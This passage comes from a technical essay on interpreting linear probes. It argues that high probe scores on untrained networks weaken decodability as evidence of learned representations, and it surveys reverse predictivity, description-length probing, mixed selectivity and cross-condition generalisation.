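The most common of these tests compares probes on the random layers with probes on the raw input. Probes were more accurate on the raw input for proteins, but more accurate on the random layers for photographs and for leading digits in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's arithmetic experiment.

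In the Pythia experiments, He and colleagues fitted probes to the words in the prompt. These probes stayed near chance on the number of the subject, so simple word cues did not explain the trained network's success. But they ignore word order, so they are too weak a baseline for the task of comparing numbers. A better baseline would have a separate input for each number in each position. By the earlier calculation, it should reach about 92% accuracy without a network, so the random layers need not have computed anything.

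Lu and colleagues varied the width of a simple random network from 2 to 2,048 units and measured how well the predicted ranking of proteins matched the true one. For 677 rhodopsins (light-sensitive proteins), the rank correlation was 0.33 at width 256, 0.48 at 512 and 0.47 at 2,048. For 160 plastic-digesting enzymes, the correlation was already 0.75 at width 16 and rose only to 0.79. Both results fit the rule that extra width hardly helps once $N$ is well above $n$.

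Lu and colleagues explain the improvement with Cover's theorem, but that theorem counts the labellings a hyperplane can fit and does not apply to predictions for new proteins. Their width sweep also does not show whether the gains come from nonlinear features or from input information that the layer passes through. Probe accuracy on a purely linear random layer would also rise with width until the layer preserved all the directions in which the sequences vary. Only gains beyond that width would be evidence of new nonlinear features.

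The most direct test would replace the nonlinearity with a linear map, but none of these studies of language models, molecules or proteins did so. Alain and Bengio came closest with their untrained digit network, in which probe error fell most at the first ReLU. The activations just before it are linear functions of the pixels, so random nonlinear features must have contributed to that drop.

The linear copy of a deeper network should keep the same random weights, convolutions and pooling. The linear copy of a transformer also needs attention weights that do not depend on the input, because softmax attention is nonlinear. The difference in score between the original and the copy would estimate how much the random nonlinear features add.

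The measurements in these studies support the theory's general rules about width, sample size and memorisation. They do not test its numerical predictions for real language models, because none of the studies calculated an expected score from the kernel at initialization. Linear regression on the inputs explains most of the result for molecules and proteins, and a table with one entry per word would be enough to explain it for many word labels.

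### Board positions as a harder test

The theory predicts much larger gaps when a label depends on many inputs together, as the position in a board game often does. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Discs never leave the board, so apart from the four starting squares, a square is occupied exactly when someone has played there. A probe could read whether a square is occupied from a sum of the vectors for the moves so far, which an untrained transformer roughly preserves.

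The colour of a disc is much harder to recover. It depends on every later flip, and each flip depends on the colours of several other discs at the time. Colour is therefore a high-degree function of the moves, and an untrained network should do little better than a guess based on who placed the disc and how often discs on that square are flipped. By this reasoning, the 99% accuracy of probes for "mine" and "yours" on a trained Othello network is strong evidence that training contributed. Accuracy over three classes (empty, mine and yours) would make an untrained network look better than it is, because many squares are empty and easy to identify. The fairest comparison would score only the colours of occupied squares.

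## Why decodability alone is weak evidence of a learned representation

If a probe can decode the colour of an Othello disc from a trained network, that is good evidence that the network learned to represent it, because a probe should rarely be able to decode it from an untrained network. Most labels in probing experiments are easier to decode, so success with them is much weaker evidence of learning.

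1. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first.
2. Probes score well on untrained networks for many labels, both in theory and in experiments.
3. For such a label, a high score is therefore nearly as probable if training added nothing as it is if training made the label readable.

Bayes' rule puts a number on the support:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{not learned})}.$$

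Suppose a probe passes if its accuracy is above 90%. It passes 95% of the time when training made the label readable and 80% of the time when training added nothing. A pass then multiplies the odds that training made the label readable by $0.95/0.80$, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to 54%. A failure would be more informative, since it multiplies the odds by $0.05/0.20$ and lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

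Now suppose untrained networks pass only 1% of the time, as they might on a hard parity. A pass then multiplies the odds by 95 and raises the probability from 50% to 99%, even though the trained network's score could be the same in both cases.

Searching for a label that passes weakens even this evidence. If a researcher tries 50 independent hard labels, each with a 1% chance of passing without help from training, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. A report of at least one pass then multiplies the odds that training helped by at most about 2.5.

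The 80% in the example applies before the researcher has tested the untrained network. Wide random networks have nearly the same kernel, so testing a few copies is usually enough to tell whether the label is easy to decode without training. If the probe succeeds on these copies, its success on the trained network is almost no evidence of learning, but if it fails on them, its success on the trained network is strong evidence that training made a difference.

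A successful probe is weak evidence when the hypothesis is vague, just as it is when the label is easy to decode. The survey by Lee and colleagues distinguishes a strong linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute. If a successful probe is enough to confirm it, then probes on untrained networks confirm it too, because linear pass-through alone makes some features readable.

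### What a gap in scores is evidence of

Trained networks often score higher than untrained ones, and this gap is better evidence of a learned representation than the trained network's score alone. If the gap is much larger than the spread in scores between randomly initialized copies, training very probably made the label easier for that probe to learn to read from that number of examples. But training can do this even if the network doesn't compute the label.

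Suppose that an untrained layer has 768 activations that vary equally in all directions, and that one direction gives the label exactly. With 400 examples and no penalty, a probe reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.52. If training removes the variation in 468 of the other directions, the probe has more examples than directions left to fit, and its $R^2$ rises to 1. The score rises because training kept the label's direction while discarding others. That may matter a great deal to the network, but the label was already present in the same direction before training.

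A gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks can also arise because training made the features that a label is computed from more prominent, as may have happened with the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B. Or training may have favoured another feature that correlates with the label.

Another objection is that a random network is the wrong comparison. A language model has to predict many kinds of text, so training may produce general-purpose features that let a linear probe recover many labels, including some that no one would expect the model to need. A random network would lack such features. Higher probe accuracy on the trained model would then show that training produced good features in general, but not that the model learned this label in particular.

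The objection is right, and it adds a third hypothesis. Suppose the probability of a pass is 1% if training added nothing, 60% if training produced general-purpose features, and 95% if training favoured the label itself. A pass nearly rules out the first hypothesis, but it favours the third over the second by a factor of only 1.6. Distinguishing the second from the third requires a different control, such as a network trained on the same inputs for another task. Jiang's transformers, which were trained to predict nesting depth, are an example. An untrained network is still the right control for testing whether training mattered at all.

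### Information that is present and information that is accessible

By the usual measure, training cannot increase the amount of information a layer contains about a label, so the common claim that a good probe score shows this amount is misleading.

As noted in the first section, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a label as the original sentence does. The proof in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes that no two words in context receive exactly the same activations. Exact matches should be extremely rare, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible activation vectors. If so, the sentence could in principle be recovered from its activations, so no information is lost. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to an untrained copy of BERT, provided that the copy gives every word in context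 its own vector.

On this view, a probe gives a lower bound on the information present, and the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is. A perfect probe would reveal facts about language, such as how much a word's context helps determine its part of speech, but nothing about the network.

Real probes are far from perfect. The same paper fitted deep nonlinear probes to a multilingual version of BERT and to fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information as the fastText vectors. Yet for parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe's remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. For grammatical links between words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.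 Since BERT's activations cannot contain less information than the fastText vectors, the Turkish result shows that the probes measured how easily they could learn to extract the information from a limited number of examples.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that makes sense of this. They specify a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about a label $Y$ given an input $X$ is the lowest expected loss that any of these predictors can reach,

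$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. The usable information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the observer sees the input instead of having to predict the label without it.

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals $R^2$ times the label's variance, up to a constant factor that depends on the units. The $R^2$ of a linear probe therefore measures the information usable by an observer who can only compute weighted sums.

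Computation can increase usable information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure of usable information as relative to the observer and points out that it puts many comparisons on one scale, in bits. One could use that scale to compare the raw input, an untrained layer and a trained layer.

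This is a good answer to the claim that probing is pointless, since it explains what a layer can add to its input. But a high probe score is still no better evidence of learning, because random computation also creates usable information. In the earlier XOR example, logistic regression can extract 0 bits about the label from the two input coordinates, but the full 1 bit from the outputs of the three random ReLU units.

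The definition also assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the set, but a real probe learns from only $n$ examples. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn discuss experiments in which each successive probe could read one more layer of BERT. Scores often fell, even though an extra layer cannot reduce the available information and a probe could ignore it. The original experimenters suggested that the added features caused overfitting. A small difference between two networks may also reflect how well the probe generalised, so the comparison needs the same $n$, the same width and several repetitions.

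### Random mixing can be useful

If a random layer makes information more accessible, its high probe score may indicate a good representation after all. Neuroscientists have made a similar case for neurons with mixed selectivity, whose responses to combinations of variables can't be predicted from their responses to each variable alone. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that these neurons, though they can look disordered, are valuable because they let a simple linear readout produce many different responses.

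Suppose an animal has to respond to 100 combinations of two variables, such as the loudness of a sound and the contrast of an image, each with ten possible values. If each cell responds to only one variable, the activity spans at most 19 dimensions, counting the offset. A linear readout can then produce only a small share of the possible assignments of responses to combinations, and it cannot compute XOR. If the cells mix the variables nonlinearly, and in different ways, the activity can span 100 dimensions, which makes every assignment possible.

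Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys fit this account. In a memory task with 24 conditions, the estimated number of dimensions reached the maximum of 24, compared with fewer than 8 for simulated cells that each responded to a single variable. The number was lower on trials when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the extra dimensions helped them perform the task.

Mixed selectivity is not evidence of learning, however. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a random recurrent network of 1,000 units on a task that monkeys had also performed, and 99.9% of the units showed mixed selectivity. In *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, random wiring also produced selectivity for combinations of three or four inputs when the cells' input branches were strongly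 nonlinear. The amount of mixing may still reflect learning, because random feedforward connections alone do not reproduce the levels found in some prefrontal recordings. Models match those levels better when they include Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

Extra dimensions can also make a readout less accurate when it is fitted to limited data. Fusi and colleagues give the example of judging which of two sounds is louder, with one cell responding to each sound. A readout fitted to a few noisy trials may place its boundary at the wrong angle. If an earlier stage first reduces the two responses to their difference, the same trials are enough to place the boundary well. They conclude that a brain needs to discard irrelevant variation and then expand what remains into more dimensions. A random layer can perform the expansion, but it does not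 distinguish relevant from irrelevant variation.

The argument for mixed selectivity therefore supports the view that random features can be useful, but it gives no reason to think that a layer with a high probe score has learned its features.

### Equal scores can hide different encodings

When a trained and an untrained network score the same, it is tempting to conclude that training added nothing. That doesn't follow either. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and replace the activations $h$ with $Ah$. A probe without a penalty can compensate exactly, because

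$$w\cdot h=(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah).$$

The probe's score stays the same however much $A$ stretches or shrinks particular directions. The label might account for half of the variance of the activations in one network, while in another its signal might be a hundred times smaller, with 10,000 times less variance. With enough examples, an unpenalised probe decodes the label equally well from both, but the later layers of the second network may hardly respond to it.

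Two models can also encode information differently even when a probe can decode it from both. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from features based on their decimal digits. The decoder could learn the systematic mapping between the two number systems. Similarly, a probe on an untrained language model might look up the part of speech of each word, while a trained model groups nouns together. The two models could score the same on words the probe has already seen, but tests of geometry and transfer to new inputs can distinguish them.

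When a probe scores equally well on the trained and untrained networks, its score is not evidence that the representation was learned. The equal scores are also little evidence against learning, especially when both are close to 100% and the trained network has no room to do better.

### What "represents" requires beyond a good score

Neuroscientists fit linear classifiers to brain scans much as interpretability researchers fit probes to networks. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) uses the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. The principle has a plausible basis, since brain cells respond to something like a weighted sum of their inputs, and a linear classifier could therefore stand in for the cells that read the pattern.

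Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false because linear classifiers are "informationally greedy". A classifier will use any difference that helps it distinguish two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. In one experiment, classifiers identified the direction of visual motion with 86% accuracy from the early visual area V1, but with only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Low accuracy can also mislead. In macaques, classifiers could not decode face identity from scans of certain areas, although single-cell recordings there showed strong responses to identity.

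Part of the difficulty in interpreting brain decoding comes from the scanner, which averages over many thousands of cells. Probes on artificial networks avoid this problem because they read every activation exactly. But they can still exploit any difference that predicts the label, whether or not the network uses it. Untrained networks show this more clearly than any brain area, since they have no competent behaviour for the decoded differences to support.

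Linking a decoder's output to behaviour strengthens the evidence somewhat. In one shape-discrimination task, researchers could decode a shape's category from both the early visual cortex and a later area. Decoding worked on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones only in the later area, so behaviour probably depended on that area. But an area's activity can also predict behaviour because it correlates with information that the brain uses elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues recommend testing a psychological model of how the brain uses the pattern. For example, people should respond faster to objects whose activity lies further from the boundary between two categories, and experiments have found this. They consider such results a promising direction but not proof of representation.

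With an artificial network, researchers can go further and change the activations directly. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

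A successful probe shows only that a property can be decoded from a network's activations, which can also be true of an untrained network. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention that makes probes for it less certain but leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention changed something else. An untrained model has no reliable preference for "is" that the intervention could weaken.

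To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers could change the activations until probes identify the word as a noun. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word. Because changing the activations also improves BERT's judgment, the test shows more than a mistake by the probe.

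These tests are demanding. No one knows exactly how the later layers read a property, so Harding asks that the intervention work on every successful probe that plausibly resembles those layers. Researchers also cannot check every other property that an intervention might disturb. In practice, they have to test several probes, choose a limited set of other properties to check, and compare the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

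Philosophers also disagree about the criteria for representation. Yetman objects that an account that ties representation to a particular task is less general and does not require misrepresentation, since even a mostly inaccurate representation can support robust success within that task. This disagreement does not affect untrained networks, because both accounts require more than carrying information.

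A layer can even meet all three of Harding's criteria without having learned anything. One example is a classifier with one random layer and a trained readout, like those of Rahimi and Recht. Removing information about the label from the random activations would ruin the classifier's answers, and correcting faulty activations would improve them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea connects representation with internal processes that serve a task, and explains how such systems arise through stabilising processes such as learning and natural selection. Training the readout is a stabilising process, so the random activations might well count as representing the label, even though only the readout learned. To show that the probed layer itself learned the representation, a researcher needs both evidence that the system uses the information and a comparison with the same layer before training.

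## Measurements that distinguish learned structure from random features

Comparing probe scores before and after training does not show how much of the activations' variance a label accounts for. Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three further measurements that are high when the activations are mostly a linear function of the quantities of interest. All three can be low for random features, even when a probe decodes those quantities from them perfectly.

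### Predicting the activations from the label

An ordinary probe predicts labels from activations. Reverse predictivity runs the regression the other way. Let $z$ be a list of $k$ factors, such as the positions of objects in a picture, and let $f$ be the activations. With the best-fitting $W$ and $\mu$,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert f-Wz-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert f-\mathbb E f\rVert^2}.$$

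$R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is the share of the activations' total variance that is linear in the factors. A linear function of $k$ factors spans at most $k$ directions, and no $k$ directions contain more variance than the $k$ leading principal components, so $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ cannot exceed the share of variance in those components.

Spectral concentration is the reverse $R^2$ computed on only the $k$ leading components, rescaled to equal variance. The third measurement, cross-condition transfer, fits an ordinary probe in one condition and tests it in another, such as the same scenes drawn in a different style.

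The eigenfunctions $\psi_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the activations show how these scores can come apart. Suppose the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, and let $\rho_i^2$ be the share of $\psi_i$'s variance that is linear in them. With unlimited examples, the ordinary (forward) $R^2$ values of the $k$ factors add up to $\sum_i\rho_i^2$, while

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\rho_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \text{spectral concentration}=\frac1k\sum_{i\le k}\rho_i^2.$$

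The forward score counts every component equally, because a probe can use large weights to amplify a component with a small eigenvalue. Reverse predictivity weights each component by its eigenvalue, and spectral concentration counts only the first $k$ components.

Suppose two directions contain the two factors, with variance 1 each, and ten other directions contain unrelated functions of the input, with variance 20 each. A probe can decode both factors perfectly, but reverse $R^2$ is only $2/202$, or 1%, against a ceiling of 20%, and spectral concentration is 0. Random layers can produce this pattern because they compute many nonlinear functions of the input, whether or not those functions relate to the factors.

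Transfer can fail because some of those functions match a factor in only one condition. If style is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the product of a factor and the style equals the factor in one style and its negative in the other. A probe fitted in one style gives some weight to this product, as it does to the XOR of truth and "not", so part of its prediction reverses in the other style.

### Random and trained networks in a simulation

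Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measurements on data whose factors they knew exactly. They sampled two factors uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to small ReLU networks. They trained some networks to output the factors through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and left others untrained.

A probe decoded the factors almost perfectly from untrained networks once the networks were about 100 units wide. The table gives the scores at width 1,024. For the last column, the probe learned from points near the centre of the square and predicted points further out.

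| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | $R^2$ further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse predictivity distinguishes the untrained network from the trained one most clearly. The other two measurements do so less well as width grows. Spectral concentration in untrained networks, for example, rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024. Dividing reverse $R^2$ by its maximum possible value would have hidden most of the difference, because the untrained network's two leading components contained only 25% of its variance. A reverse $R^2$ of 0.2 is therefore about 80% of the maximum.

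The two trained networks decode equally well but differ in reverse $R^2$. Reading a factor from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights, so weight decay favours moving the factors into high-variance directions. A lower reverse $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that a network learned less about the factors.

### Object positions in DINOv3

The main test on a real network used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the factors were their 12 position coordinates. The table compares a trained DINOv3 with 768 activations to untrained copies.

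| Measurement | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward $R^2$, fixed ridge penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward $R^2$, tuned ridge penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse $R^2$ as a share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

More than half of the apparent gain in forward $R^2$ came from the penalty. Activations in the untrained encoders had 14 to 29 times less variance than those in the trained ones, so the same penalty restricted the probe much more. Any comparison with an untrained network needs a penalty tuned separately for each network.

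DINOv3's reverse scores are well above those of its untrained copies but far below those of a network whose activations mainly encode the 12 positions. This is unsurprising, since nothing in DINOv3's training singled out those positions. Within the DINOv3 family, the positions were decoded better from larger models but explained less of the variance in their activations. Reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest, so it is not a measure of quality.

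In a control, linear probes on the raw pixels of the same scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached a forward $R^2$ of 0.995 and 42% of the reverse ceiling, both higher than DINOv3's figures. The positions were therefore already linearly readable in the input, and the untrained layers obscured them. The trained network kept the positions prominent or made them prominent again, but its advantage over the untrained network does not show that it had to work them out.

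### When the untrained network scores higher

On simpler pictures, reverse predictivity can favour the untrained network. Images in the dSprites dataset show one plain shape on a black background, and those in the other two datasets in the table show simple coloured objects. Each cell gives the value for the trained DINOv3 first and the untrained one second.

| Dataset | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
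|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

In image datasets such as 3D Shapes, a few factors such as size and colour account for much of the pixel variation, and the raw pixels already have a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84. A random network whose features stay close to its input therefore scores well just by passing the pixels through linearly.

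For some networks, training also did little or nothing to improve transfer between the two cartoon styles. For CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, the probe's correlation in the new style was 0.34 on the trained network and 0.31 on the untrained one. For the image network ResNet-50, it was 0.27 on the trained network and 0.46 on the untrained one. A probe's transfer is evidence of learning only if a probe on the untrained network transfers less well.

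The results on 20,000 photographs of celebrities were closer to those on the cartoon scenes. The factors were 40 attributes such as hair colour. The trained encoders reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, and the untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

### Description length and the learning curve

A different approach asks how many examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both fit the same probe to all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length in bits is

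$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2p_s(y_i\mid h_i),$$

where $p_s$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_s$ examples. Confident correct predictions cost almost nothing, and wrong ones are expensive.

Suppose a probe encodes 10,000 yes-or-no labels, using 1 bit per label until it has seen enough examples and 0.1 bits per label afterwards. A probe that needs 100 examples produces a message of 1,090 bits, and one that needs 4,000 produces a message of 4,600 bits, although both end up equally accurate.

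The message length is the area under a learning curve that plots the probe's error on new examples, in bits, against the number of training examples. Voita and Titov roughly doubled the training set at each step, so the last block contained half of the labels. The length therefore depends heavily on the probe's error after training on half the data and very little on its error after training on 1%.

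"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the word vectors. It tests this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on part of speech and 96.3% accurate on a control task that gives each distinct word a fixed random label. The part-of-speech labels took 173 kilobits to send and the control labels took 302, so code length distinguished the real regularity from the random one even though accuracy was higher on the control task.

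They also replaced all the layers above the word vectors with random matrices. The next table compares the word vectors alone, the first random layer and the first trained layer.

| Label | Accuracy in percent: words / random / trained | Kilobits: words / random / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Grammatical link between two words | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
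| Type of phrase | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1,149 / 1,081 / 570 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 60 / 65 / 51 |

For part of speech, the random layer is only 2.1 points less accurate than the trained one, but its message is 53% longer. Random layers supplied 168 of the 270 kilobits saved on part of speech but only 16 of the 169 saved on semantic roles, and the rest of the savings needed training. On the last label, random layers made the message longer, even though accuracy rose slightly.

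A shorter message after training shows that training made the label easier to learn. It does not show why, or whether the model uses the label. Both versions kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison also leaves out what those vectors had learned.

### When a compressed representation helps a probe

A network can make a label easier to learn without having been trained on it. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simple case in which "pretraining" finds the $m$ leading principal components of unlabelled inputs, and a linear regression on those components then learns from $n$ labelled examples.

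Compression helps because each extra component lets the regression fit more of the noise in the labels. With $m$ components and $n$ labelled examples, where $m < n$, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2m/(n-m)$ to the error. With 400 labelled examples, that is $0.03\sigma^2$ for 10 components and $3\sigma^2$ for 300. But compression also discards any part of the label that lies outside the retained components.

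Pretraining needs enough data to find the right components. Suppose inputs have 1,000 dimensions, one direction has variance 3, and the rest have variance 1. With up to 250 unlabelled inputs, the leading principal component contains essentially no information about the high-variance direction. Its squared overlap with that direction is 0.5 with 1,000 inputs and 0.93 with 10,000.

For a label that lies along the special direction, Njaradi and colleagues found three regimes. When unlabelled and labelled data are both scarce, the probe should keep all the components, since the leading ones are unreliable. When unlabelled data are plentiful but labelled data are scarce, it should keep very few. With many labelled examples, it can again keep nearly all. Noisier labels and better alignment with the leading directions both favour keeping fewer components.

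Probes on Pythia language models behaved similarly when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labelled examples, keeping only the leading components helped more for models that had trained for longer. With much larger labelled sets, it hardly helped. With only about 100 examples, the best number of components was high again, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to weak alignment between sentiment and the leading directions.

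### Generalising across conditions

Neuroscientists developed *cross-condition generalisation*, a test that resembles transfer between drawing styles. It measures a decoder's accuracy in conditions that were absent from its training data. In an example from *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, a decoder is trained to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes, then tested on blue ones.

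Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, compared this with shattering dimensionality, which measures how many different labels a linear decoder can read. They trained monkeys on four images whose correct responses and rewards depended on which of two contexts was in effect, and the context switched without warning. The four images and two contexts give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Shattering dimensionality is the average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions.

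If each condition evokes an unrelated random pattern of activity, decoders can read all 35 divisions of the conditions, but they don't generalise to new conditions. Part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex showed this pattern for context. Just after an image appeared, a decoder identified the context with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance.

Bernardi and colleagues also report that generalisation for context was worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly. This contrast is weak because ordinary accuracy also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07 compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for generalisation, and its estimates were much noisier.

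The result was clearer in an artificial network that learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A decoder could read all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two equal groups from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two divisions the network had learned generalised significantly better than chance. The other 33 serve as controls with the same inputs, architecture and training.

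Learning also appears to change generalisation in the brain. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that, early in learning, cells that distinguished two contexts with one pair of colours did not do so consistently with another pair (correlation −0.15). Late in learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder fitted to one pair worked on the other.

### Why random expansion can reduce generalisation

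Random connections to a larger layer are enough to raise shattering dimensionality, as *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) explains. *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) describes how the effect of these connections on generalisation depends on how many units are active at once.

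The XOR square gives a simple version. Let shape and colour each be $+1$ or $-1$, and take a wide random layer of on-off units with normally distributed weights. Each unit fires if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and a fraction $p \le 1/2$ of the units fires on any one input. Two inputs that differ in one property then have a fraction $p^2$ of the layer's units active in common, and two that differ in both properties have none.

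These similarities give XOR an eigenvalue $1-2p$ times that of shape or colour alone. A decoder that learns shape from red inputs keeps a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of its signal on blue ones.

| Share of units active | Relative eigenvalue of XOR | Signal retained in the new colour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1% |

Sparser activity makes XOR easier to decode but generalisation more fragile. With unlimited units and no noise, even a 1% signal would give the right answer. But with 1,000 units and 1% of them active, about four random draws in five contain no unit that responds to the same shape in both colours, so the decoder performs at chance.

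The best fraction of active units depends on the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that random categories are easiest to learn when fewer than 10% of units are active, while smoothly varying targets are easiest to learn with much denser activity. In the fruit fly's smell system, moderately sparse activity may balance telling odours apart against recognising the same odour again, according to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*.

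Good generalisation does not prove learning either. The random layer in the table generalises perfectly when half of its units are active, because shape and colour were already separate in its input. A representation can also do well on both measures. Bernardi and colleagues show that a large enough distortion of a square arrangement of four conditions can make XOR readable while context and reward value still generalise.

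### Changing the input while keeping the probe

Testing a probe under new conditions can also reveal that it relies on the wrong part of the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* probes $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The probe was trained to predict the fraction of the task's time remaining, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 on ordinary examples.

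The researchers then changed the object named in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, but not the images. The robot in the images was still moving the pear, so it was making no progress on the new task. The probe's output barely changed, which suggests that it estimated progress from the images alone.

They fitted a new probe in a later layer and added training examples with changed instructions, all labelled as showing no progress. The new probe responded to the change, but its $R^2$ on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. It also doesn't meet the paper's definition of strong decodability, which requires success on changed inputs *without* retraining. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to detect a mismatch between instruction and scene, but without an untrained network as a control, it doesn't show that the model learned to track progress on the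 instructed task.

The researchers also pushed the activations along the first probe's direction to represent the robot as further along. The readings of probes in later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those of the later stage. The researchers concluded that progress is not steerable.

### How the penalty affects tests of use

A failed push may be the fault of the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that probes without a penalty tend to choose directions that have almost no effect on the model. Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_v^2$, a ridge probe's weight is

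$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(v,y)}{\sigma_v^2+\delta/n},$$

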